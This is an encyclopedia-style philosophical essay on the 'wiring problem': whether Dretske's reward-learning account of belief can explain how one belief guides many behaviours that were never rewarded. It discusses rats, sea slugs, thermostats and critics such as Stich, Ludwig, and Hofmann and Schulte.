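# Can learning from reward explain why one belief guides many untrained behaviours?

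## What is the wiring problem?

The wiring problem, in the philosophy of mind, concerns how learning connects what an agent knows to what it does. Learning from reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever action was rewarded in it. But one thing a person has learned can guide a great many actions, most of which were never rewarded. The problem is to explain how the one learned state became connected to all that behaviour, and whether what the state is about affects the behaviour. Philosophers came to the problem through the work of Fred Dretske (1932–2013), an American philosopher at Wisconsin and later Stanford who used the conditioning of animals as his model for belief. It also arises in artificial intelligence, because engineers train many AI systems by reward.

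A woman believes there is beer in her fridge. If she wants a beer, she walks to the kitchen. If a thirsty friend calls round and she wants to be a good host, she tells him where to find one. If she is writing a shopping list and wants to save money, she leaves beer off it. If her housemate tends to drink her beer and she wants some left for Saturday, she may lock the fridge and hide the key. Her belief stays the same throughout, but her behaviour changes with what she wants. She has probably walked to the kitchen and found a cold drink hundreds of times, but she may never have hidden a fridge key.

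Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, lists some of what goes with believing that there is beer in one's fridge: looking in the fridge when one wants a beer, offering beer to a guest, being surprised if the fridge has none, and concluding that there is something in the fridge. He adds that the list has no natural end. The same belief can also go with opposite behaviour. His character Joe is stingy with his beer, so he may not offer any to a thirsty guest or admit to having any, but nobody would conclude that Joe thinks his fridge is empty.

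A rat in a Skinner box, the small cage in which psychologists study learning by reward, provides a comparison. In the version that Stich (1990) describes in *Building Belief*, the experimenter closes a switch that turns on a light and connects a bar to the food dispenser, so pressing the bar produces food only while the light is on. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe what the training changes. At the start, the rat already has some inner state that occurs when the light is on, but that state does not make it press the bar. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. Gradually the inner state comes to cause the pressing. The training has built up one connection, the one the rat was using when the food came.

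### Beliefs, desires and concepts

A belief is an inner state that represents the world as being a certain way and helps to guide behaviour. A desire is an inner state that sets the aim of the agent's behaviour. On the usual account, given in the encyclopedia entry *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), a belief typically causes a person to behave in a way that would tend to satisfy her desires if the belief were true. This account doesn't tie a belief to any particular action, because the suitable action also depends on what the person desires. Beliefs also depend on each other in guiding action. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge won't go to the kitchen for it if she thinks the fridge is in the garage.

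A concept is a reusable representation of a kind of thing, and it can occur in many beliefs. The woman's concept of beer occurs in her belief about the fridge, her belief that beer goes flat and her belief that her housemate likes it. A case from Schwitzgebel shows how much depends on concepts. Suppose Joe knows his fridge is packed with Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is beer. He will presumably go to the fridge when he wants a Budweiser, and tell a guest who asks for beer that he has none. Does he believe there is beer in his fridge? Schwitzgebel thinks cases like this have no clear yes-or-no answer.

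Schwitzgebel also doubts that a belief is a single inner state. On his view, to believe something is to match a certain pattern of dispositions closely enough, much as being hot-tempered means tending to flare up, cool down slowly and so on. Most of the argument about Dretske assumes the rival view, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini call representationalism, that beliefs are representations in the mind that help cause behaviour. Some version of the wiring problem arises on either view. On Schwitzgebel's, there is no single state whose connections need explaining, but we still have to explain how a person acquires the whole pattern at once from one glance into a fridge.

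Dretske uses "representation" in a technical sense, which he builds from the simpler notion of an indicator. An indicator is a state that occurs, in the given circumstances, only when some other condition holds. A wide ring in a tree trunk, for example, indicates a year of strong growth. What a state indicates can depend on the circumstances. Stich repeats Dretske's example of a doorbell, whose ringing indicates a visitor in an ordinary neighbourhood but would not do so in a place where animals regularly pressed the button. A representation is an indicator that has the function of indicating something. An engineer puts a strip of two bonded metals into a thermostat because the strip bends with the temperature, so the strip has the function of indicating temperature. Having such a function makes error possible. A tree ring has no function to fail at, but a jammed thermostat strip misrepresents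 the temperature, and the woman's belief is wrong if her housemate has already emptied the fridge.

### What reward strengthens

The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the first general theory of learning by reward in 1898, after watching cats escape from boxes. Blaisdell (2008) recounts the experiments in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*. Thorndike shut a cat in a box with food visible just outside, and the cat could get out by working a device such as a lever or string. At first it clawed, bit and squeezed at everything for eight or ten minutes, until it made the right movement by luck. Over repeated trials, the cat gradually stopped making the useless movements and got out faster.

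Thorndike concluded from this that an action becomes stronger in a situation where it has desirable consequences, and weaker in a situation where it has undesirable ones. He called this the law of effect. A reward here is a desirable consequence, such as food or escape. In Thorndike's theory, the cat learns only a link between being in the box and making the movement. The food strengthens the link but is not part of what the cat learns, and Thorndike did not think the cat understood how its movement opened the door. Edward Tolman and later psychologists disputed this because rats in experiments appeared to expect particular rewards. However, Thorndike's version of the law makes the wiring problem easiest to see.

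In operant conditioning, an action becomes more frequent in a situation because reward followed it there, as happened with the cats and the rat. In classical conditioning, the reward arrives whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs got meat powder after a bell regardless of their behaviour, and came to salivate at the bell. It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of learning is at work. Blaisdell describes a 1979 experiment in which Holland sounded a tone before giving animals food, but withheld the food whenever an animal approached the food tray during the tone. If the animals had been learning from the results of approaching, they should have learned to stay away, but they learned to approach. Their approach came from the pairing of tone and food, even though it looked like an attempt to get the food.

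Studies of classical conditioning have also shown biologists what a trained link can physically consist of. Lockery and Stich describe work on *Aplysia*, a marine mollusc that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. Experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with a shock to the animal's tail. Afterwards the gill responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to another siphon neuron whose activity they had not paired with the shock. Further studies found that the training had very selectively strengthened an existing connection, at the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. Lockery and Stich caution that biologists at the time knew much less about operant conditioning, so the mollusc work illustrates what a trained link can be but doesn't settle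 what happened in the rat.

Reinforcement learning in artificial intelligence has much the same parts. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in some situation, called a state, chooses an action and receives a reward along with a new situation. The agent is usually a computer program, and the reward is a number. The agent learns a policy, the rule by which it selects actions in each situation. IEEE's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as "a mapping from states to actions". Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time, without giving it labelled examples of correct choices. In many current systems, a neural network holds the policy, and training changes the strengths of the connections inside the network.

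### The links that reward never touched

The law of effect explains part of the beer case well. Going to the fridge has often led to a drink, so the thought of beer in the fridge now tends to make the woman go there when she wants one. But before tonight, no belief of hers about beer had ever led her to hide a key, so reward has not had a chance to strengthen a link between the two. Hiding the key is an untrained behaviour, meaning one that a learned state produces even though reward never strengthened the link between them.

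"Untrained" describes the link between the belief and the behaviour, not the skill. She may have hidden birthday presents, diaries and spare cash all her life, and reward may well have made her good at it. That history explains why she can hide things, but not why a belief about beer should now lead her to hide something.

Rough arithmetic suggests that even a long life could not supply the missing rewards one by one. An agent with 1,000 beliefs and 100 desires has 100,000 ways of pairing a belief with a desire. If each pairing needed its own ten rewarded trials, the agent would need a million trials. Most pairings call for no action, which lowers the number, but most human actions draw on several beliefs at once, which raises it much faster. For example, to hide the key sensibly, the woman has to consider when her housemate gets home, which drawers he opens and whether he has a spare. She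 also needs to get it right the first time. And she may have formed her belief about the beer only a minute ago, from a note on the door, in which case that belief has no history of reward.

She no doubt works out what to do, but that ability is what needs explaining. A belief that can enter into her reasoning already has open-ended connections to behaviour, and the law of effect does not explain how reward for a few actions could have produced such a belief. This is a bigger problem for Dretske than for someone who thinks that rats and people have quite different kinds of mind. He regards the rat's state as a simple belief, a "proto-belief", and according to Lockery and Stich the only major difference he sees between it and a human belief is that humans have more beliefs, in much richer networks.

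### The causal question and the explanatory question

The hidden key raises two questions. The causal question is how a learned state comes to produce suitable untrained behaviour. The explanatory question is whether what the state represents helps to explain that behaviour. They are easy to confuse because an everyday explanation seems to answer both, such as that she hid the key because she believed there was beer in the fridge and wanted to keep it. Dretske explains his own trip to the kitchen in the same way. In a passage that Lockery and Stich quote, he says he went because he was thirsty and "because I thought there was still a beer left in the fridge".

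Suppose a neuroscientist answers the causal question completely. She traces how the woman's brain came to have its present connections, then follows the activity from the state that is the woman's belief, through the planning of the trick, to the muscles of the hand that drops the key into a drawer. Her account mentions cells, voltages and chemicals, but not beer. A reader could still wonder whether it made any difference that the state was about beer, or whether its physical properties alone produced the behaviour and would have done so whatever it represented. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske maintains that facts about representation can help to cause behaviour even though biological events trigger it. That claim needs a separate argument, which more detail about the neurons cannot supply.

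Conversely, answering the explanatory question doesn't solve the wiring problem. There is a decent case for answering yes, because the woman would have left the key where it was if she had believed that the fridge held only milk. So what she believes seems to matter to what she does. But someone could accept this and still not know what in her past made a belief about beer available for hiding keys as well as for fetching drinks. It also wouldn't help an engineer train a machine to do the same.

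Discovering a general-purpose reasoning mechanism in the brain would not settle the matter either. If learning gave people a procedure that takes any belief and any desire and produces a plan, that would answer much of the causal question. But the procedure might respond only to the physical form of the states, as a calculator adds figures the same way whether they stand for apples or debts. One would still have to show that what the beliefs represent helps to explain the behaviour.

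In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske aimed to show that a person's reasons can explain what she does even if neurons cause all her movements. His argument depends on how learning connects a belief to behaviour, so it may not explain behaviour that was not learned this way. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk raised this objection, which Dretske reports in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour* (1996) as the complaint that his account "cannot be extended to cover novel behaviours".

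## How does Dretske explain a learned behaviour by what an inner state represents?

Melnyk's complaint about novel behaviour is aimed at an explanation that Dretske designed for behaviour trained by reward. The explanation starts from an unusual view of behaviour as a process in which an inner state, C, causes a bodily movement, M. The movement is only the last part of the process. Dretske takes this view because, as Lockery and Stich explain, he thinks behaviour needs a cause inside the animal. If someone pushes a woman's arm, her arm moves, but she didn't move it. Similarly, when an experimenter lifts a rat's paw and sets it down on the bar, the rat didn't move its paw.

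Dretske's argument depends on this distinction. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) contrasts the questions "Why did my arm move?" and "Why did I move my arm?" The first is about what caused an event, while the second, on Dretske's reading, is about why the inner state C caused the movement M. A neuroscientist who has traced the nerve signals to the muscles has explained the movement, but Dretske thinks a person's reasons can still explain why C caused it.

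### Triggering and structuring causes

In an example from Lockery and Stich, you are sitting in a friend's house as the day gets warmer, and his garage door suddenly opens. The heat bent the metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit and sent current to the motor that lifts the door. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that set off the process on this occasion. It doesn't explain why the thermostat is wired to the garage door rather than to the furnace or the doorbell. Your friend may have found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or done it as a joke. Whatever led him to wire it that way is the structuring cause, which made the house a system in which a rise in temperature opens the garage door.

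Dretske uses a computer mouse as an example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Ludwig points out that a structuring cause is itself a triggering cause of something earlier, the wiring, which the later trigger needs in order to have its effect. A structuring cause is therefore not an extra kind of cause. Dretske proposes that when we explain behaviour by reasons, we are giving structuring causes. The rat's inner state, not what it represents, moves the paw when it occurs. What the state represents helps to explain why it has that effect rather than another or none.

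Lockery and Stich, who criticise much of the account, think this part of it is valuable. If one rat presses a lever when a light goes on and its identical twin does not, a complete description of each rat's circuits, from eye to paw, would not explain why the circuits differ. That explanation requires looking at what happened to each rat and in what surroundings.

### How training recruits an indicator

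For Dretske, an indicator C occurs only when the condition F that it indicates holds. Ludwig notes that Dretske made this requirement explicit in a later reply to critics, saying that C indicates F when P(F | C) = 1 under certain fixed background conditions. One indicator can indicate many things at once. For example, a wide ring in a tree from a dry region may indicate both a wet year and a year of strong growth.

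An engineer wires a strip into a thermostat partly because of what the strip indicates. But this explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs and purposes, and Dretske is trying to explain how beliefs and purposes can matter at all. He needs a case where something gets wired up because of what it indicates without anyone intending it, and he finds one in operant conditioning.

In the rat's case, let F be the condition that the light is on, C the inner state that occurs only when F holds, and M the pressing movement. The rat gets food only if it presses while the light is on, so the rewarded presses are those it makes in state C. Over many trials, C comes to cause M. Dretske calls this recruitment, the process by which learning gives an indicator control over a movement because of what it indicates.

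Suppose C had occurred at random, whether or not the light was on. Many presses made during C would then have brought no food, and C would have been no better a guide to when to press than any other state of the rat. Training would not have made C cause pressing. So the fact that C indicates the light helps to explain why C now causes pressing.

The same training gives C the function of indicating that the light is on, so by Dretske's definition C now represents that the light is on. Since C also helps to guide the rat's behaviour, it is the rat's proto-belief. Dretske takes the idea that a belief is a map "by means of which we steer" from the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong. A diagram in *Explaining Behavior* summarises his account: C indicates F, C causes M, and C causes M because it indicates F.

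C can now be wrong. If a fault in the trained rat's eye later sets off C in the dark, C misrepresents the box, and the rat presses without getting a reward. The same fault before training would have made C a poor indicator but not a mistaken belief.

### Why food counts as a reward

Food strengthened the link between C and pressing, but a pebble dropping into the tray presumably would not have. Dretske explains the difference by what the rat wants. Ludwig reports that Dretske identifies a pure desire for a result R with an animal's tendency to build a link from an indicator to a movement when that movement produces R while the indicator is present. A hungry rat's desire for food is, on this account, that tendency with food as R.

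Desire therefore helps to establish C's control over the movement as well as to produce the movement. The light explains why this indicator, rather than another, gained control, and the rat's desire for food explains why it gained control over pressing, the movement that brought food. After training, C and the desire cause the movement together, so a hungry rat presses as soon as the light goes on, but a rat that has just eaten its fill may well ignore the light.

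On this account of desire, wanting food is just the tendency for food to strengthen links. Saying that food strengthened the link because the rat wanted food is still somewhat informative, though it can sound like saying that a pill brings on sleep because it has the power to bring on sleep. The explanation implies that the link formed because pressing brought food, rather than because of, say, the dispenser's click. An experimenter could check this by letting the dispenser click without delivering anything. The explanation also implies that a rat with no appetite would have learned little, but it doesn't specify what the tendency physically is.

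### The scheme in a sea slug

Dretske's account could fail on biological grounds. It requires animals to have identifiable inner states that indicate conditions outside them and parts of the nervous system that produce particular movements, and it requires training to connect the two selectively. Lockery and Stich compared these assumptions with the neurobiology of the 1980s. Work on touch and vision had shown that states of the nervous system vary with particular stimuli, and researchers could produce a twitch, a scratch or a blink by stimulating the right region of the brain or spinal cord.

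Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes neurons in the owl's brain that fire only when a sound comes from one region of the space around the bird. These neurons are indicators of the sound's location, and they help control a movement by sending signals to an area that helps turn the head towards the sound. However, the example does not show training connecting the indicators to the movement.

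Lockery and Stich turned to the conditioned gill withdrawal of the sea slug *Aplysia*. The slug's parts correspond closely to those in Dretske's account. More than twenty sensory neurons each indicate touch on a particular region of the siphon, so each can serve as a C. A motor neuron produces M, the withdrawal of the gill. Another neuron responds to the tail shock and supplies the reinforcement.

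The fit is not exact, because an electrician who connects a thermostat to a garage door runs a new wire, whereas training the slug strengthened an existing connection. Lockery and Stich don't think this harms Dretske's account, and they seem to be right. The account requires that what C indicates explains why training favoured this connection over the others, and it doesn't matter to that explanation whether the connection is new or just stronger.

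There is a bigger difference between the slug and the rat. A shock to the tail makes the gill withdraw even in an untrained slug, so the training had to select a sensory neuron but not a movement. The rat's training had to select bar pressing from everything else rats do in boxes. Lockery and Stich answer that the slug's classical conditioning and the rat's operant conditioning are alike in the respect that matters, because in both, the C that gets selected is the one whose stimulus accompanied reinforcement. They add that theorists could use the principles of classical conditioning to model operant conditioning. That makes it reasonable to expect something similar in the rat, but nobody had found it there.

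The slug also raises a doubt about whether the connection strengthens because the sensory neuron indicates touch, as Dretske's scheme says. The connection strengthens when the neuron fires at the right time relative to the shock. If an experimenter used an electrode to make the neuron fire at those times, without touching the siphon, the same mechanism would presumably strengthen the same connection. So the slug fits Dretske's account, but it equally fits a rival account on which the timing of the neuron's firing fully explains the strengthening, and its indicating touch matters only because touch normally makes it fire.

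### Which condition does the state represent?

Even if training has recruited C just as Dretske describes, it isn't obvious that C represents the light. Stich lists other things that C indicates, given how the experimenter built the box. C occurs only when power is reaching the laboratory, the city's power grid is working, the experimenter is in the lab, the switch that turns on the light is closed, and a second switch has connected the bar to the food. C also indicates both that pressing the bar will now produce rat chow and that pressing it will now produce food.

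Stich rules out the power supply but sees no way to decide between the light and the food, because Dretske relies on an intuitive grasp of "function" and never analyses it. The choice affects whether the rat can be wrong. If the wire to the dispenser comes loose, the light may still come on, but pressing will bring no food. The rat's belief is then true if C represents the light's being on, and the rat is just unlucky. The belief is false if C represents that pressing will bring food, even though the rat's brain and training are the same on either description.

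The same problem arises outside the laboratory. Stich's other example is a dog, Fido, whose master Clyde beats him when drunk. Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears Clyde drunkenly fumbling with the door lock. Does Fido's inner state represent the sound, the fumbling, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's nasty mood, or that Fido will get a beating unless he hides?

Dretske anticipated the question in *Explaining Behavior*. His answer is that C represents the one condition whose indication explains why C came to cause M. This works well enough for the power grid. A state that indicated only that the grid was working would also have been present in the dark, so it would not have indicated when pressing was rewarded. But the answer doesn't settle whether C represents the light or the food. C was useful because it indicated when pressing was rewarded, and it did so by indicating the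 light, so an explanation of the training seems to need both facts.

Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's answer is wrong even where it gives a definite result. They use one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid monarchs. Viceroy butterflies taste fine but look like monarchs, so the bird avoids them too. A few monarchs lack the substance. The bird learned only from the foul-tasting monarchs, so by Dretske's answer its inner state should represent only foul-tasting monarchs.

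To show why they find this implausible, Lockery and Stich suppose that pressing in the light brings the rat food only some of the time. By the same reasoning, C would represent only the flashes on which pressing brought food, even though the rat can't tell those flashes from the rest and keeps pressing at all of them. If C instead represents whatever sets it off, which is the natural alternative, then the bird's state represents monarchs and viceroys alike, and the bird makes no mistake when it turns down a viceroy. C could then never misrepresent anything, whereas a belief must be capable of being false.

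Dretske had worked on a version of this problem in his essay *Misrepresentation*, which Richardson summarises. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads them down and away from the oxygen-rich surface that would kill them. An experimenter with a bar magnet can draw them up to the surface, where they die. Dretske argues that, in such a simple creature, it is an open question whether the magnets represent the direction of north or the safe water, but that in a more complex creature it may not be. Suppose a bacterium could also detect the bright light near the surface, and that either signal could send it downwards. Neither signal would then be necessary, so its inner state would have the function of indicating what both are signs of, the dangerous water.

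A critic can object that the state might represent "bright light or the wrong magnetic direction". Dretske replies that an animal that learns by association keeps adding new signals to this list, so what the state represents would keep changing. But we think that what a representation is about stays the same.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't solve the problem for the simple case of the rat in Stich's box, which has one signal and one trained response. If the rat later learned to press at a tone as well, and the tone worked through the same inner state, C, then Dretske's reasoning would favour reading C as representing what the light and the tone have in common, which is that pressing now brings food. Either way, C's meaning becomes definite only through learning beyond the one link that was supposed to provide it.

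Stich also raises a problem with indication itself. He describes a bird species that lives across a whole state, where monarchs are everywhere but viceroys are common only at one end and thin out to none at the other. Where there are no viceroys, the bird's inner state indicates monarchs. Where viceroys are common, it can indicate only "monarch or viceroy", since the bird can't tell them apart. Stich asks where the change happens, and whether a bird in the middle that avoids a rare viceroy has made a mistake. According to Richardson, Dretske replied in 1990 that indication requires perfect reliability, so the bird's state indicates monarchs only where the chance of meeting a viceroy is zero. Richardson objects that no natural correlation is perfect, because a strong wind could always carry a viceroy across the state. If Dretske meant only that the chance must be negligible, he would have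 to say how small a chance is negligible. Dretske admitted that he had no principled answer, but said the same difficulty arises in many areas of philosophy.

Richardson thinks a proper analysis of "function" can save the account, and he starts with the one the philosopher Larry Wright gave in 1973. On Wright's analysis, F is the function of X if X is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of X's being there. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so the sound is not its function. This makes "function" clearer but helps less with the rat, because C's connection with the light isn't a by-product like the heart's sound. The light and the food are both part of the history of how C came to control the pressing.

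If nothing settles whether C represents the light or the food, then we can't explain the pressing by saying that C represents the light rather than the food. At best, we can explain it in terms of a cluster of correlated conditions. That may be enough for a rat, but people's beliefs are often more specific.

### Is meaning the structuring cause?

One can also doubt that people who ask for someone's reasons are asking about the past. Ludwig imagines a person who we know has existed for only five minutes. If she opened a window, we would be comfortable explaining that she wanted fresh air, even though she has no learning history. Some philosophers would deny that such a person has any thoughts. Ludwig replies that she could have existed for thirty years, so long as her dispositions did not come from recruitment. He doesn't rest his case on this intuition, and his other arguments are stronger.

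Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that even if behaviour has structuring causes, facts about meaning (facts about what a state has the function of indicating) are not among them. They first argue that Dretske's claim would force him to divide meanings much more finely than people ordinarily do. A point of Ludwig's suggests how this could happen. The fact that C came to cause some movement because it indicated the light doesn't explain why C causes pressing rather than, say, pulling a chain. Dretske could explain this by including the movement in the meaning. But then a rat that had learned to press in the light and a rat that had learned to pull a chain in the light would have states with different meanings, although both states seem to represent the same thing.

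Hofmann and Schulte also argue that even these finely divided meanings are the wrong candidates, because facts about what C indicates would explain the behaviour better. Ludwig had already given a reason to think so, based on the order of events. On Dretske's account, C gains its function by coming to cause M. C therefore already causes pressing by the time it represents the light, so representing the light can't have made it cause pressing. C came to cause pressing because it indicated the light during training, before it represented anything.

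Ludwig finds that Dretske can't say that representing the light consists in having indicated it, because almost anything that has existed for a while has indicated something, so tree rings and puddles would have representations too. Dretske can exclude them only by requiring that C's indicating the light explains C's control over behaviour. But then "C causes pressing because C represents the light" expands into "C causes pressing because C's indicating the light explains why C causes some movement", which puts the fact that an explanation exists where the explanation itself should be.

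Dretske replied to an early version of Ludwig's paper at a conference in 1991. According to Ludwig, he said that representational properties are relevant to explanation because they point to the properties that caused the behaviour. This is partly right. If I am told that the rat presses because it thinks the light is on, I learn roughly where in its history to look for the cause. But pointing to a cause doesn't make a property a cause, and Dretske wanted to show more than that explanations by reasons are useful.

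Hofmann and Schulte's final argument is also against indication. They hold that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, meaning that certain conditions actually occurred together. Suppose two rats have the same training. In the first, C can occur only when the light is on. In the second, a certain rare noise would also set off C, but the noise happens not to occur during training. C indicates the light in the first rat but, strictly speaking, not in the second. Yet in both rats C occurs with the light, the pressing and the food on exactly the same occasions, so both learn to press, and the difference in what C indicates doesn't affect the wiring. The imagined electrode in the sea slug suggests the same conclusion.

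Their paper appeared the year after Dretske died, so he could not answer it. The best answer on his behalf is probably that in the ordinary case the coincidences were no accident. C kept occurring at the right moments because it depended on the light, and without that dependence the food would not have kept arriving during C. So what C indicated still explains the wiring, because it explains the coincidences that produced it. This seems right, and it keeps the light in the explanation of the rat's behaviour. But it defends only the explanatory role of what C indicated, not that of the meaning C acquired afterwards.

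A state's meaning could explain more if the state acquired it in one round of learning and then brought it to another. Suppose a rat has learned to press in the light and later learns to pull a chain in the light. C already represents the light when the second training begins, so the objection about the order of events no longer applies. Dretske offered a two-level reply like this to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who had accused his account of circularity. Baker answered that the reply was incompatible with Dretske's view that a state has meaning only because of its role in structuring behaviour. Richardson tries to repair the reply by allowing a state to have a "standby" function, a job of indicating something before it controls any behaviour. He then supposes that more sophisticated learning mechanisms recruit states because they already have such a job. Meaning would then help explain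 why a state is recruited, but only if the second training doesn't succeed merely because C and the light occur together again, as they did the first time. Richardson's proposal needs a mechanism that responds to a state's existing function, and the conditioning of rats and sea slugs gives no evidence of one.

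## Why does that explanation fall short for untrained behaviour, and what did Dretske reply?

Dretske meant his explanation to cover people as well as trained rats. In *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Bij de Weg quotes a passage from *Explaining Behavior* that compares a thermostat, which turns on the furnace when the room cools, with a duke, who stands up when the queen enters. The queen's entry causes the duke to believe that she is entering, and this belief makes him stand. Dretske then asks why the belief has this effect rather than some other. He says that when we explain behaviour by an agent's reasons, we are "always looking for a structuring cause".

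A structuring cause of the duke's standing up might be that his parents praised him as a boy whenever he stood for royalty. But suppose that one evening he is playing cards for money, which the queen has forbidden, and when she comes in he sits on the cards to hide the game. He has the same belief as on every other occasion, but he has never sat on a pack of cards before. Because Dretske says "always", he is committed to finding a structuring cause here too, and no past reward for sitting on cards can provide one.

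The objection takes two premises and a conclusion:

1. Recruitment explains why a state C causes a movement M by citing past occasions on which M brought a reward while C was present.
2. Most of the behaviour that a belief guides has no such past.
3. So recruitment does not explain most of the behaviour that a belief guides.

The first premise restates Dretske's account of operant conditioning, which applies to desires as well as movements. Bij de Weg quotes Dretske as describing the desire that works with C as a desire for "whatever reward or reinforcement promoted C into a cause of M". So each trained belief is paired with one desire, the desire for whatever trained it. The woman who hides the fridge key wants to have beer left on Saturday, but she was trained to go to the fridge by getting a cold drink there and then. Her belief is therefore working with a new desire as well as guiding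 a new movement.

The second premise rests on the familiar fact that one belief can lead to many different behaviours, which Ludwig calls the plasticity of behaviour. Suppose a man believes that you have insulted him. If he is timid or good-natured, he may do nothing. If he has a quick temper, he may insult you back, hit you, or plan to embarrass you in public. Next week he may react differently to the same belief. Ludwig points out that you can't predict anything about what the man will do from this belief alone. If the belief got its meaning when C came to cause M, that meaning is "utterly irrelevant" to explaining why C later causes some other movement.

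The second premise is less secure for animals. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons for acting that are specific to one context, which she calls "islands of practical rationality", without having inferential promiscuity, the capacity to bring any belief to bear on any other. If a rat's state guides only its pressing in the box, recruitment may explain everything the state does. Dretske could then keep his account for such animals and give it up for people, but that would make the rat a different case from people, and he needs it to be a simple case of what people have.

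Bij de Weg gives an everyday example of someone acting for a reason without having been trained to. A man is about to cycle to a friend who needs help when his wife asks him to post a letter. If later asked why he posted it, he can say that he was on his way to his friend. Bij de Weg argues that this is a real reason but not a cause in Dretske's sense, because the trip doesn't indicate an opportunity to do his wife a favour. He concludes that reasons can explain what we do without causing it. That conclusion seems too strong, because in Bij de Weg's own description the man would not have posted the letter if he hadn't been going out, so the trip did make a difference. The example is better evidence that a consideration can affect behaviour by combining with others, even if reward never linked it to the action.

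Ludwig published his version of the objection in 1993, before Dretske's 1996 exchange with Melnyk. Earlier criticism from Lockery and Stich concerned how precisely a state represents anything, which would be a problem even for a rat that only ever pressed a bar. Dretske admitted to Melnyk that he had not extended his account to novel behaviours, but said that it could be extended and that Chapter 6 of *Explaining Behavior* had been about exactly this. His admission fits a little awkwardly with his claim about Chapter 6. Presumably he meant that the chapter provides a basis for the extension, in the form of reasons that interact, without developing it into a full explanation of new behaviour.

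### Counting the links

An imaginary agent with, say, 20 beliefs, 10 desires and 30 actions shows the size of the gap. If one belief and one desire together select an action, there are 20 × 10 × 30 = 6,000 possible links, and training has to strengthen the right ones and leave the rest weak. But beliefs often work in pairs, as when the woman takes account of both the beer and her housemate. The 190 possible pairs of beliefs give 190 × 10 × 30 = 57,000 possible links. With three beliefs at a time, there are 342,000.

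An agent could instead combine its states. It would store its 20 beliefs, its 10 desires and what each of its 30 actions leads to, then work out which action would lead to what it wants, given what it believes. This would take 60 entries if each action always had the same result, but results depend on the circumstances. Turning a key locks an unlocked fridge but unlocks a locked one. If the agent needed a separate entry for how each belief affects each action, it would have 600 entries for its actions and 630 in all, still about a ninetieth of 57,000.

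The difference matters most when the agent learns something new. For the agent with separate links, a 21st belief pairs with each of the 20 old ones, adding 6,000 possible links, all untrained. The combining agent adds the belief and at most 30 entries for how it affects the actions, and can then use the belief together with everything else it knows.

This doesn't prove that people work like the second agent. The first agent needs only one suitable action for each combination of two beliefs and a desire, so 1,900 strong links would be enough. The second agent stores less but has to work out what to do each time, which is slow and can go wrong. However, when the first agent meets a new combination, it can't use its links to choose an action. People meet new combinations every day and often act sensibly.

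### Generalisation and chaining

Trained animals do more than repeat the exact behaviour that was rewarded. A defender of recruitment might hope that the known ways training spreads also explain untrained behaviour.

Training spreads to similar stimuli. A rat that has learned to press in a bright light will probably press in a slightly dimmer one, and the bird that avoids monarchs also avoids viceroys. The new stimulus triggers the old state, which produces the old movement. This may help to explain how the woman finds the beer in a friend's fridge that she has never opened. It doesn't explain why a belief that used to make her go to the fridge now makes her hide a key. If anything, the spread of training should make her more likely to get a beer the more the kitchen looks as it did on earlier evenings.

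Training also spreads to similar movements. A rat that learned to press the bar with its right paw may use the left one if the right is sore. Ludwig says he is not objecting to variation of this kind, such as the many ways of tying one's shoes. But as movements, hiding a key is no more like fetching a bottle than posting a letter is. Hiding the key and fetching the bottle both help the woman to get beer, but an agent can use that similarity only if it already knows what its actions lead to. Some untrained behaviour is the opposite of what reward strengthened. The woman has always said yes when friends asked if there was beer, but tonight she tells her housemate that there isn't any.

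One could also describe M so broadly that fetching, hiding and lying all count as the same kind of behaviour. Ludwig argues that only the description "whatever this belief causes" would be broad enough to include everything the belief might lead to. But then it would be empty to say that training recruited the belief to cause M.

Chaining, in which each step produces the cue for the next, explains more behaviour. A trainer might reward a rat for pressing a bar while a light is on, then set up a chain that turns on the light when pulled. The rat learns to pull the chain and then press the bar.

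Chaining could even produce a sequence that no trainer has rewarded as a whole. Suppose a rat has learned in one box to pull a chain in the dark for water, and in another to press a bar in the light for food. An experimenter then puts the rat, hungry and thirsty, into a dark third box, where pulling the chain turns on the light and pressing the bar then brings food. The rat may well pull the chain, press the bar when the light comes on, and eat. It is using two links it had already learned, and they work in a useful order because the experimenter built the box that way. To an observer, though, it looks as if the rat pulled the chain in order to turn on the light.

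In *Content, intention, and explanation*, Hilbert raises a related objection to Dretske, based on the limits of chaining. Hilbert argues that even if Dretske's theory explains single behaviours, it has trouble with extended, coherent sequences. A sequence is coherent if its steps help bring about a goal, or make sense only assuming the agent will reach the goal. In chaining, the fit between the animal's internal structure and its environment guarantees this coherence, as it does in the third box. Hilbert holds that this does not explain other coherent sequences.

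The woman's week could contain both sorts of step. On Wednesday she hides the key, which helps keep the beer until Saturday. On Thursday she invites two friends round for a drink and borrows chairs for them. Borrowing chairs doesn't protect the beer, and she would have little reason to do it if she didn't expect to have any. Hiding the key also doesn't produce a cue that triggers the invitation, as the light triggers the pressing. If her housemate moves out on Friday, she will probably put the key back but keep the chairs. A chain can't drop only the step that has lost its purpose, because it contains no record of what each step is for.

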